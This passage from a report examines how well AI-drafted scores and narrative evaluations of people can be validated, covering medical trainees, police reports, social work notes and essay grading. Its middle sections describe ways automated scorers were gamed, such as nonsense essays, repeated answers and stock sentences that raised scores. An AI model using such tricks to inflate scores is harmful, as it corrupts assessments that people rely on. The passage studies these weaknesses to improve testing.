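PRMSE had no accepted pass mark when they wrote. Calculating it requires at least a sample of responses that several people have rated. Testing companies can pay for those ratings, but an annual appraisal normally has one writer, so the employer would have to ask for a second appraisal from a manager who knew the employee's work equally well.

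### Extra evidence for language models

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Debelak and Ziegler say developers can often prevent this through the model's settings, but a model running on varying cloud hardware may still be inconsistent. In that case, they recommend giving it the same input repeatedly and measuring how much the scores vary. They also suggest making small changes to the instructions, because a score that depends on the prompt's wording partly measures the prompt. Lorié and Dadey are stricter about state tests. They say an operational scoring system must give the same output every time, and its developers must validate it against human ratings.

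Debelak and Ziegler also propose tests that alter the essays, which they tried on DistilBERT, a small language model. They used 12,976 student essays on eight topics, training the model on 60% of them to tell high-quality essays from low-quality ones and keeping 20% for the final test.

They first split each essay in two and scored the halves separately. A reliable scorer should give both halves similar scores, and after a standard correction for length the agreement was about .91, where 1 is perfect. But the model rated most whole essays high and most half-essays low, which may mean that it marks short texts down, as Page's word count does.

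Next they inserted ten random letters into each essay, a change that should hardly matter. The correlation between the scores before and after was above .99, and they judged the model robust. But in the test set, about one in seven of the essays that the model had rated high dropped to low. With fifty typos, which ought to lower the score, more than a third dropped, but the correlation was still above .99. Anyone who adopts these tests should therefore count how many people's results change, because the correlation can stay high even when many ratings drop.

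Debelak and Ziegler's fairness test compares the model with human raters separately for each group. The essays came with no information about the students' sex, age or background, so Debelak and Ziegler used essay topics as the groups and presented the result only as an illustration. On one topic, the model's share of "high" ratings was 12 percentage points above the human raters' share.

ETS has published broader principles. Johnson (2025), in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, sets out five:

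- fairness and the reduction of bias
- privacy and security
- transparency, explainability and accountability
- educational impact and integrity, which includes valid inferences about what people can do
- continuous improvement

These general principles are easy to agree with, but some of Johnson's practical advice would be hard for an employer to follow. He asks developers to define the population a system will serve and check that its training and evaluation data represent that population. He also wants them to specify the system's output, the human judgment it is meant to reproduce, and the groups it must treat fairly. The supplier of Farrow's software would struggle to specify the human judgment, because eleven supervisors each judged one shift and nobody judged the whole year until Farrow read the draft.

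Supporters of validation also want human review, but they don't think every review counts. Lorié and Dadey argue that the more the human depends on the AI, the greater the threat to validity. They see the least risk when experts use AI to suggest exam questions, because the experts can recognise a bad question and could write their own. They see the most risk when teachers receive AI recommendations based on their students' test answers and can't see how the system arrived at them. Lorié and Dadey would let those teachers ask what a recommendation is based on and make it easy for them to do something else.

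Farrow falls between the two. She is an expert and could have written the evaluation herself, but she had spent only two weeks with Wilk and did not look at the forms. On this view, an institution can't treat her review as a safeguard until it has checked what she can review.

### A narrative is not a score

All the calculations above need numbers or categories, and Wilk's file contains neither. The comment "would benefit from greater confidence in team communication" has no place on a numerical scale, and no second rater wrote a paragraph to compare it with. Even if one had, the number of words the two paragraphs shared wouldn't reliably show whether they agreed about Wilk. Debelak and Ziegler concede that their methods can't be applied to verbal feedback and leave that problem to future research. Lorié and Dadey discuss AI-written narratives in score reports and say that these complicate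 both validation and comparison between students.

People who want to validate narratives anyway can reply that a narrative is made up of claims, and that someone can check each claim against the evidence. Two doctors who have the forms and the attendance log could independently mark every evaluative claim in Wilk's draft as supported, unsupported or contradicted:

| Claim in the draft | What the sources contain | Likely verdict |
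|---|---|---|
| He delayed escalation | One form, describing a 40-minute delay | Supported, if 40 minutes was too long |
| This was a pattern | The same form and no other | Unsupported |
| He needs more confidence in team communication | "Quiet on rounds", and no comment about confidence | Unsupported |
| His engagement with teaching was inconsistent | 31 of 40 sessions, with most absences after night shifts | Open to dispute |

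The verdicts are categories, so the hospital could calculate how often the two doctors agree and what share of the software's claims are unsupported. It could also adapt the tests that Debelak and Ziegler ran on essays. If the software still writes "pattern of delayed escalation" after the hospital removes the November form, something is badly wrong. Changing only the trainee's name should not change the judgment. Adding two more late calls should make "pattern" a fair description.

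This reply is good within its limits, and the check it proposes would have caught the worst sentence in Wilk's evaluation. The check would also take less work than it seems to, because the hospital would apply it to only a sample of drafts. How large that sample must be is a separate problem.

But checking claims one by one can't catch what the draft leaves out. The supervisor's remark about good reflection does not appear in the evaluation, so the two doctors would have no claim to mark. Every sentence in a draft could be supported and the draft could still mislead, because it included one bad night and omitted ten good ones. The doctors would also have to list what matters in the forms and look for it in the draft. To do that, they would have to agree on what matters, and deciding that is much of an evaluator's job.

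The verdicts also depend on unwritten standards. One late call is not a pattern and five probably are, but doctors could reasonably disagree about two. In an essay exam, a scoring guide settles such questions in advance, and raters practise on sample essays until they apply it consistently. A hospital could write a guide for words like "pattern" and "inconsistent", but it would be harder to write one for tone, or for how much weight a reader will give a criticism that comes first.

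The most serious gap is that the check compares the draft only with the file, which may be wrong about Wilk. Two favourable forms are missing from the file, and most of the other eleven contain only ticks. A draft that reflected those eleven forms accurately would pass, but the committee would still know little about his clinical judgment. This problem hardly arises with essays, because the essay is the performance and the rater has all of it. To find out whether a well-supported evaluation is also true, the hospital would need evidence from outside the file, such as a judgment written by a senior doctor who had watched Wilk work and had not yet seen the draft.

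## The case against letting AI draft judgments of people

People who hold the restriction position can grant that Farrow might have checked her draft carefully and that the hospital might have tested the software first. They would still not want AI to draft some judgments. They have four arguments for this, which don't all cover the same judgments.

### An evaluation is testimony

One argument against AI drafting is that an evaluation is testimony, and that signing an account written by software is a poor substitute for giving one's own. A reader who trusts an evaluation trusts that its author saw something and drew a conclusion from it.

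Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applies the argument to police in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (2024). An officer's memory is separate evidence from the body-camera video, and the two can disagree. If software writes the report from the video, the report summarizes the video instead of recording what the officer remembers. The officer may also have noticed things that the camera could not record, such as whether a man seemed frightened or hostile. Memory is malleable, so reading the draft first may change what the officer remembers. Stanley also worries that the software could pick up a background remark that the officer never heard, which could then be used to justify a search after the fact.

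HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness* describes an extreme case from a federal judge's ruling on immigration enforcement. An agent gave ChatGPT one sentence and several images of an encounter and asked for a "professional narrative".

The argument would apply fully to the November supervisor, who was there, but it fits Farrow less well. She worked with Wilk for two weeks, so even an evaluation she wrote by hand would mostly report what other people saw. If relying on other people's observations disqualified the software, it would also disqualify her and every committee that writes about a trainee from colleagues' notes. She can testify to her own conclusion about his year, but she had not reached one when she opened the draft.

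### The subject is owed an explanation

According to this argument, anyone who signs a criticism of Wilk owes him the reasons for it. Farrow has none to give, because the software generated the phrase.

In a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, the medical humanities scholars Kirsten Ostherr, Eivind Engebretsen and Angela Woods explain how this can happen even when the software seems only to take notes. They discuss ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note. According to Durham University's summary, they argue that a scribe works more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer, because it selects, rewords and brings in assumptions. The note may leave out a patient's hesitancy, according to Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?* If the scribe were a clinician, the patient could ask why they left it out.

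*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (Ursin and Salloch, 2026) similarly argues that AI scribes obscure who accounts for a record's wording and omissions, but it concedes that clinical notes have always been selective. People also often make up reasons for their judgments afterwards, so a manager's fluent account of a rating may have little to do with how the manager reached it.

Stanley argues that criminal defendants need to know how the evidence against them was produced, including the instructions Axon gives the model. An officer can't supply those instructions, however carefully he reads the draft.

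### Writing is how the evaluator decides

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as part of how social workers make assessments and form professional judgments. It cites an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text of some kind. That figure includes emails and data entry, which presumably involve little judgment.

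Ursin and Salloch cite doctors who say the same of clinical notes, particularly in complex cases. If Farrow had started from a blank page, she would have needed a second late call before writing "pattern", and would have looked for one. She might also have noticed how little she could learn from the forms. *Clinician as editor*, a 2024 essay in *The Lancet*, warns that an AI scribe determines the wording and style of a note, leaving the clinician to edit them.

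For police, the main benefit of writing a report may be its effect on the officer. Stanley cites the law professor Andrew Ferguson, who thinks that having to write down the reasons for a stop or search reminds officers of the limits on their power.

Ursin and Salloch warn against equating typing with reasoning, since a doctor who isn't typing may listen better. They fear that doctors will lose the work of pulling information together, trying out a provisional assessment and noticing gaps. In one study they cite, burnout among clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. Less exhausted doctors may make better judgments, but the study did not measure the quality of their judgment.

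The claim that writing improves judgment can be tested, but its supporters mostly argue for it from professional experience. A good test would have some evaluators write their own evaluation of a person and others edit an AI draft about the same person, then compare how well each group understood that person.

### Some stakes are too high for ordinary review

*Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. The report can affect whether prosecutors bring charges, whether a judge detains the accused before trial, and what plea the accused accepts. If the officer misses an error, there may be no other document to expose it.

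In December 2023 a government department in the Australian state of Victoria reported that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT when drafting a report for the Children's Court. The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences, according to *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) by OVIC, the state's information commissioner. OVIC found that the report contained inaccurate personal information and played down the risks to the child. This did not change the outcome, according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*.

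Supporters of this argument need only claim that institutions won't insist on careful review, even if it is possible. Axon gave police forces an option to insert absurd sentences into drafts, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers were reading them. Its chief executive admitted that most agencies said they wouldn't use the option. Draft One's default settings excluded felonies and arrests, but Stanley quotes Axon executives saying that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions".

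This is good evidence about how agencies behave, but it can't justify a ban without a comparison to what happens when people write the reports without AI. Tired officers make mistakes in their own reports, and a late child protection report can also leave a child in danger.

### Who has refused AI drafts

In September 2024, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept any narrative written with AI assistance. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) identifies the office as the first in the United States to publicly announce such a policy.

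In the memo, which GeekWire published, chief deputy Daniel Clark described an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Clark wrote that a reviewing officer on a deadline could easily miss the error and would then swear to it under penalty of perjury. Because Draft One kept no draft, the officer could not later show that the software had made the mistake.

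Clark's reasons concern errors and proof, and he hoped that prosecutors would be able to rely on such reports "in the near future". His refusal is therefore a weaker precedent than it first appears, because someone who believed that only a witness can testify would not expect better software to help. The refusal appears to stand, since EFF still cited it in December 2025, although Washington State has since passed a law on disclosing police use of AI, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

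HCAMag's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH* reports that OVIC ordered the department in Victoria to block ChatGPT and several similar tools for two years. The order dates from September 2024, so it may have lapsed. JPMorgan's ban is narrower because it doesn't cover the wording of reviews.

Other prosecutors have stopped short of refusing. Jones's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (2026) says the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution. In Arizona, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office sent police a suggested disclosure in November 2026, after a court commissioner questioned AI-assisted arrest narratives. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) quotes the disclosure, in which officers declare that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid". An officer who had Draft One compose the narrative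 could hardly sign this statement truthfully.

### What carers think

Meers and colleagues ran an experiment on how fair people find AI notes. They recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed answers from the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful when a social worker visits to assess what help is needed.

The researchers randomly varied whether the social worker typed the notes herself, corrected an AI summary of a recording, or used the AI summary unchecked. In all three versions, she made the decision about Alex's needs herself. The carers then rated the process on nine aspects of fairness, using a five-point scale. The table gives the average ratings for five of those aspects.

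| The process... | Typed notes | AI notes, reviewed | AI notes, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

Unreviewed AI notes did significantly worse than both reviewed AI notes and typed notes on eight of the nine aspects. Reviewed AI notes did not differ significantly from typed notes on six aspects (five according to the article's text, but six in its results). Typed notes did better on the other three: privacy, treating Alex as a person, and collecting no more information than necessary.

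Supporters of sign-off could reasonably cite these results, since review reversed most of the decline. But the carers read that the social worker had checked the summary for accuracy and corrected it where necessary. The experiment therefore measures what people think of a review they know took place and can't show how often real reviewers check and correct summaries.

The rating for treating Alex as a person stayed lower even with that assurance, which gives the restriction position some support. But both AI versions involved recording a tearful person and the typed version didn't, so part of the gap may have been due to the recording. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of AI.

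The sample was not representative of the public, and Alex was hypothetical. More importantly, attitudes can't establish whether notes are accurate or what Alex is owed, since carers might be content with a process that misdescribes Alex. Their attitudes still matter in practice, because people who distrust the process may tell the social worker less.

### Thin memories and hidden use

Supporters of restriction tend to compare AI with a supervisor who watched closely and thought carefully before writing. Few supervisors do this, and under a ban on AI many subjects would again get recycled texts like Rodriguez's old letters and Burke's award. This is a fair objection to the view that a ban is enough, but it doesn't show that software would improve the evaluations.

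Bans may also push the practice out of sight. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) reports that a Seattle police sergeant acknowledged using AI after a complaint about internal reports, when the department had no AI policy of its own. According to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, some departments can't tell which of their reports AI wrote because officers pasted the drafts in.

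Reading the reports more closely would not help much. In a study described by the ACLU of Oregon, 92 senior officers with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports tried to identify which ones Draft One had drafted, and did no better than chance. A refusal like King County's gives a police force a good reason not to buy Draft One, but it relies on officers to be honest about using a chatbot in their browser, which may be worse for privacy than Draft One. None of these cases shows that a ban increases hidden use, which evidently happens without one.

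Stanley suggests that officers could instead save time by recording a spoken account of the incident, which software would transcribe and lightly tidy. The department would keep the audio. The officer would still have to remember the incident and put the account in order, so this meets most of the objections from testimony and from writing. It might have helped Wilk as well, because a supervisor could say much more in two minutes than the November form contains.

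### If AI drafts prove more accurate

If reviewed AI drafts turned out to contain fewer serious errors than evaluations people write themselves, the high stakes would count against a ban, because it would expose defendants and children to more mistakes. Most of Clark's objections would no longer apply either, if the software also kept its drafts.

Even if AI drafts were accurate, the argument from writing would still hold where writing also makes people think about what they are recording. Farrow has to plan Wilk's third year, and she might skim an accurate draft without understanding him well enough to do it. An officer who never has to write down the reasons for a search may also become less careful about having reasons before starting one.

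Even if AI drafts were flawless, the signer's own testimony would still matter when the signer was a witness. An accurate summary of the video gives the court nothing beyond what the video shows, and the court may never learn that the officer remembers the incident differently. Police could avoid this by recording the officer's account before anyone generates a draft.

The argument from explanation depends least on whether the software is accurate. Even if the software were right about Wilk, Farrow would still have no reasons to give him. But she could get them by reading the eleven forms before she signed, so the argument supports a duty on signers to read the forms more than it supports a ban on the software.

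## How accurate AI drafts and scores are

Most research on the accuracy of AI evaluation concerns scores, because scores are easy to compare. Some recent results are excellent and others are poor. The evidence on narratives consists of a few small studies and many anecdotes.

### Scores

AI does best on short answers with a clear mark scheme. GPT-5 reached a quadratic weighted kappa of .95 with human raters on school mathematics answers, mostly scored from 0 to 4, according to *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4 reached .81 in the same study but matched the human score exactly only 54% of the time.

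Essays are harder, but one large study found that AI marks them well too. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) used 32,534 answers to mock versions of the exams that British pupils take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer. In English, GPT-5.5's average agreement (kappa) with the examiners was .75, higher than the .65 between the examiners themselves. That result comes from 899 answers to only eight questions, and the researchers picked the best model for each subject after seeing the results. They also work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the answers.

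University work produced much weaker agreement. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The highest kappa for any model or combination of models was .62 at Cambridge, .42 at Nottingham and .35 at Manchester Metropolitan, all below the usual minimum of .70. Human markers often disagree too. In earlier studies of British psychology degrees, the correlation between two markers ranged from .47 to .93. The best single model at Cambridge had a correlation of .67, within that range, but the best at each of the other two universities was just below it.

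The models also bunched their marks in the low 60s. When human markers scored two assignments 10 points apart, the models typically scored them about three points apart.

| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

A second human marker would show some of this pattern, because a very high or very low first mark is often partly luck. But the models' marks were also 17% to 54% less spread out than the human marks, depending on the model and university. If software compresses evaluations of people in the same way, it will be least accurate about the strongest and weakest people, whom a later reader most needs to identify.

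Getting a second score from another model would not help much. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human markers least. Neither telling them to spread out their marks nor giving them the university's full marking criteria made them more accurate.

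The gap in accuracy between universities should worry anyone who buys software based on a trial elsewhere. Differences in the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest is due to differences in the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking, but Corsi and colleagues could not tell which.

Estonia may one day use AI to help mark its national school-leaving essays. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested several models, all since superseded, on 781 trial essays from year 9 and 764 from year 12. On a 27-point scale, the models' average error ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 points. Between 36% and 68% of their totals fell within the human range. This test was generous because the range ran from the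 sum of the lower human scores in nine categories to the sum of the higher ones. GPT-4.1 gave the year 12 essays 4.7 points more than the human average, and a stricter prompt reduced the excess by only 0.4 points.

Those nine categories matter because workplace evaluations have categories too. A holistic rubric asks for one overall mark, while an analytic rubric asks for one on each trait, such as organisation or grammar. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared the two using open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a kappa of .60 on essays given one overall mark. On two collections with separate marks for each trait, its best averages were .32 and .41. The essays and the kinds of students also differed, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

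On grammar, Llama's kappa was only .20, and its marks were about a point too low on a five-point scale. Because this bias was so consistent, a sample of five essays was usually enough to detect it, and an institution could correct for it fairly easily. Errors in judging content were less predictable and would be harder to correct.

Few studies test AI grading under real classroom conditions. Heinrich, Baily and colleagues ran randomised trials with 271 students and 3,080 short answers for *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (2025). For each question, the instructor graded about ten randomly chosen answers. GPT-4 then graded the rest, using the instructor's grades and comments as examples.

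In the trial, AI grades predicted a student's performance on other questions about as well as the instructors' grades did, though results varied between classes. Students rarely asked for a regrade, but did so slightly more often when a human had done the grading. They were also slightly more likely to find the feedback helpful if a human had written some of it. These results are encouraging, but the trial did not compare AI and human grades for the same answer, so it can't show how often they would have agreed. Nobody complained about getting too many points, so regrade requests would not reveal lenient grading.

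### Length, polish and stock phrases

An AI score can match human scores for the wrong reasons. It may depend on construct-irrelevant features, which affect the score but aren't part of the quality it is supposed to measure. Essay length is the classic example. Older scoring engines were easy to exploit through such features. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program that generated grammatical but meaningless essays from a few keywords, and commercial scoring software gave them high marks.

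Newer engines can have the same problem. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite a 2025 study in which pasting a second copy of a response below the first raised one such engine's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

Walsh and Ivan then tried similar tricks on a system built with OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The system scores a test of personal and professional skills, in which students read about a situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and write what they would do. The test is closer to an evaluation of Wilk than an essay exam is, because writing quality isn't supposed to count. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and had the system score them again.

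| Change to the answers | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Restate the situation | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Simplify to about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Raise to about a thirteenth-grade reading level | 3.22 |
| Swap in an answer to a question about another skill | 1.69 |

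Padding no longer raised scores, and repetition lowered them. Spelling errors hardly affected scores, even when the researchers randomly changed up to 30% of the characters. But the stock sentence still raised scores a little, which is a concern for workplace evaluations because they are full of stock sentences.

Walsh and Ivan consider the effect of vocabulary very small. That was true of modest changes, but scores for the simplest and most elaborate versions differed by a third of a point. Some of that gap may be due to lost content, since the simplest versions were also the shortest. The study covers one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. Unlike a chatbot that a manager pastes notes into, that system uses the language model only to identify features of an answer, and a separate formula turns those features into a score.

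Other studies also found that length affects scores less than it did. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), one family of AI-written answers was 2.3 times as long as another but scored no higher when the model judges had a rubric. Length may influence human graders more. Kucia and colleagues found that human marks on the holistic essays correlated with length at .71, compared with .47 for Llama's marks.

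Polished writing can raise the scores AI gives. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote 20 essays in informal language while keeping the content the same. Two older open-weight models, told to ignore style, still took off an average of 1.9 and 1.2 points out of 10. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave research papers higher scores as the share of AI-polished text increased.

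Corsi and colleagues found that the average of their models' marks was associated with 20 of 33 surface features, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while human marks were associated with only five. Averaging several models' marks strengthens such associations by itself, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, if AI appraisal tools are similarly influenced by polished writing, an employee who has a chatbot edit a self-evaluation may get a more favorable draft evaluation from the manager's software than a colleague who writes plainly.

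### How narratives go wrong

A narrative can be wrong in more ways than a score, which can only be too high or too low. At least four kinds of narrative error have been documented.

An AI draft can invent something that nobody said or did. One social worker found a draft that "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" although the client had "at no point" talked about it, according to the British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

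Omission means leaving out something the reader needs. *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, describes a draft that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets. The social worker wanted it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child.

Overstatement makes a claim stronger than its source allows, as when software counted an employee's attendance at meetings and labeled them a "strong communicator". It can also make a serious fact sound harmless. Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2025) report in *AI is being used in social services* that, in the child protection case in Victoria, ChatGPT described a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy".

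A change of tone can alter how a reader sees the person even when every fact stays the same, so checking the facts would not catch it. One social worker in the CELCIS example called her tool's way of referring to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

All of those examples except the ones about the employee and the doll come from one study, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and prejudice?* According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, the study's researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Most interviewees were social workers who had used AI transcription tools, and the others included managers who bought or evaluated the tools.

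The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, told the CELCIS webinar that some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. Some said they could work close to normal hours for the first time in years. They felt more present in meetings because they weren't taking notes, and one used the time she saved to message children about their day at school. The tools also seemed to help neurodivergent staff cope with the workload.

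Besides the false report of suicidal thoughts, even the enthusiasts had seen misspelled names, the wrong people's names and passages of "gibberish". Some were also uneasy about recording children, particularly children with bad memories of police interviews.

The quickest reviewers only looked for glaring errors before pasting the draft into the council's system. Some who checked line by line saved no time. None of the people interviewed said that AI errors had got into their own records, but some reported seeing possible errors in their colleagues' work. The institute probably didn't interview only careful reviewers, so some interviewees' own records may also contain errors.

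The study can't show how often these errors occur, and the institute doesn't claim it can. Calculating an error rate requires counts of the errors and of the statements or documents checked, and interviews don't provide either. People can report only the errors they noticed, and they probably remember a false suicide risk much better than a missing sentence. The interviews also don't compare AI drafts with the notes social workers write themselves. Parker accepts that AI drafts may be as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better, if people use the tools responsibly.

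The councils' own evaluations focus on time saved, so they don't fill the gap. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that Magic Notes had made case records more detailed and accurate, but the pilot results he described were about hours saved and staff wellbeing. He also said managers check that records are personal to the child and don't look AI-written, which is sensible but won't catch a well-written mistake.

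### Errors in feedback to medical students

One randomised trial did count errors. In *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, 13 instructors at Yale watched first-year students interview actors playing patients, then gave the students spoken feedback. Six then wrote up their feedback unaided, and the other seven edited drafts that GPT-4o had made from transcripts of the sessions.

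Raters scored each note from 0 to 5, giving a point for each element of good feedback it contained, such as a specific thing to improve. They didn't score whether the feedback was true. The median score was 2 for unaided notes and 3 for AI-drafted ones, whether or not an instructor had edited them. Longer notes had more chances to earn points, and the edited AI drafts had a median length of 312 words, compared with 45 for unaided notes.

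A researcher compared eight unedited AI summaries with the transcripts. The summaries contained 117 separate pieces of feedback, of which eight misrepresented what had happened and two referred to events that were not in the transcript. The error rate was therefore 8.5%, or an average of more than one error per summary. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that.

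The instructors' edits corrected seven of the eight misrepresentations but neither of the two invented events. This is surprising, because someone who was in the room should easily spot an invented event. Two cases are too few to support a general claim, but they count against the assumption that a signer who was present will catch the worst errors.

The trial also can't show whether the AI drafts were less accurate than the unaided notes. The six unaided instructors never switched on the recorder, so there was no transcript to compare their notes with. A 45-word note presumably contains fewer errors than a 312-word one, if only because it contains fewer claims. Conditions were also good for AI drafting, because the software had a full transcript, it was prompted to summarise feedback rather than create any, and the instructors knew that researchers would read the results. By comparison,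 Farrow's software worked from eleven forms that were mostly ticks.

### How accurate people are

Human evaluations are the right comparison, and they are not very accurate either. The best-known workplace estimate comes from *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000), which analysed ratings of 4,492 managers by their bosses, peers and subordinates. In its two datasets, the individual rater's tendencies accounted for 62% and 53% of the variation in ratings, while the performance of the manager being rated accounted for only 21% and 25%.

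Two bosses may see an employee do different things and both be right, yet the analysis behind these figures can count their disagreement as rater tendencies. The figures therefore don't prove that an appraisal mostly describes the appraiser, though people often quote them as proof. In 2010, Hoffman and colleagues used a different statistical model and found that the rater's position, such as boss or subordinate, explained much more of the variation in ratings than earlier work had suggested, while general performance explained less. The larger role of position is somewhat reassuring, because people in different positions see different parts of a job.

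Exam marking is better organised than most appraisals, with trained markers and written criteria, but markers still disagree a good deal. In Estonia, two experts mark each final-year essay blind. Karjus and colleagues report that in 2024, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker because the first two were too far apart, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher score. Students presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so the success rate would be much lower if every essay were appealed.

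AI drafts do not have to be very accurate to be as accurate as the evaluations people write now. But if five managers evaluate the same employee over the years, their different quirks partly cancel out, while the same software could repeat one error in all five evaluations.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies checks AI-drafted and human-written narratives about the same people against the same evidence. A hospital could do this with trainees whose work it had documented unusually well, for example by recording debriefings after each shift.

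For each trainee, one doctor would write an evaluation without AI, the software would draft another, and a second doctor would review a copy of that draft in the time doctors normally have. Assessors who didn't know the source of each evaluation would then look for unsupported claims and omissions. They would agree on a list of important events before reading any of the evaluations. They would also need a category for claims they couldn't check, because a doctor may remember something true that nobody wrote down.

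It would be difficult to keep the assessors from knowing which evaluations AI helped write. In the Yale trial, raters correctly identified 58 of 62 AI-assisted notes and all 32 human ones. To hide the source, someone would have to break each evaluation into separate, plainly worded claims before the assessors read it. That would remove the tone, so another group would have to read the full texts and say what they would decide about the trainee.

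The study could be a manageable size. Suppose that 5% of the claims in unaided evaluations are wrong, and 2.5% of those in reviewed AI drafts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 900 claims from each group. At the Yale rate of roughly 15 claims per summary, that means about 60 AI-drafted evaluations, and more unaided ones if those are shorter. In practice it would need more of both, because errors cluster when one doctor is careless or one set of forms has little detail.

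The assessors should also grade each error by how much harm it could do. Otherwise a misspelled name would count as much as a false report of suicidal thoughts, and software that made fewer errors overall could still do more harm.

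## Which groups AI evaluations disadvantage, compared with human ones

Good overall accuracy can hide errors that fall mostly on one group of people, so researchers who look for subgroup bias compare groups directly.

### Why a gap is not yet bias

Suppose trainees at Farrow's hospital who studied medicine abroad average 3.3 out of 5 for communication, and the other trainees average 3.6. The software might be marking them down for unusual phrasing. But some of them might be working in a second language for the first time and find communication harder. They might also be assigned more night shifts, when fewer senior doctors are around to see them at their best. The hospital can't tell from the averages alone which of these explains the gap.

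The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) cites the testing *Standards*, under which a gap between groups calls for closer scrutiny but doesn't prove bias. The council likens criticising a test for reflecting social inequality to "blaming a thermometer for global warming". It was defending college admissions tests, and the comparison is fair only once somebody has checked that the test measures what it is meant to measure.

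### How researchers test for bias

One test compares the software's scores with human scores for the same work, group by group. The software may be biased if it scores one group 0.2 points lower than people do and another group 0.5 points lower. A gap of 0.2 points for everybody would mean only that its scoring is stricter than people's, with no group treated differently. Testing programmes can set a limit on differences between groups, like the .10 in WestEd's example.

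This test's weakness is that the human scores may be biased. Suppose the trainees who studied abroad deserve 3.6, like everyone else, but the hospital's doctors give them 3.3. Suppose also that all the software matches the doctors' scores for the other trainees.

| Who scores the trainees from abroad | Average | Difference from the doctors | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 3.3 | | |
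| Software that copies the doctors' bias | 3.3 | 0 | Passes |
| Software that scores fairly | 3.6 | +0.3 | Fails |

With a standard deviation of 0.80, the fair software's difference is 0.375, nearly four times the limit, so the hospital would reject the better product. It could reduce the problem by asking several doctors to score written work without knowing who wrote it, but this wouldn't work for scoring how Wilk handles a sick patient, because anyone watching would know who he is.

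A swap test needs no human scores. Researchers give the software the same material twice, changing only the person's name, pronouns or dialect. If the outputs differ consistently, the change must be the cause. The test is based on counterfactual fairness, which means that a system would treat a person the same way if only one trait, such as their gender, had been different.

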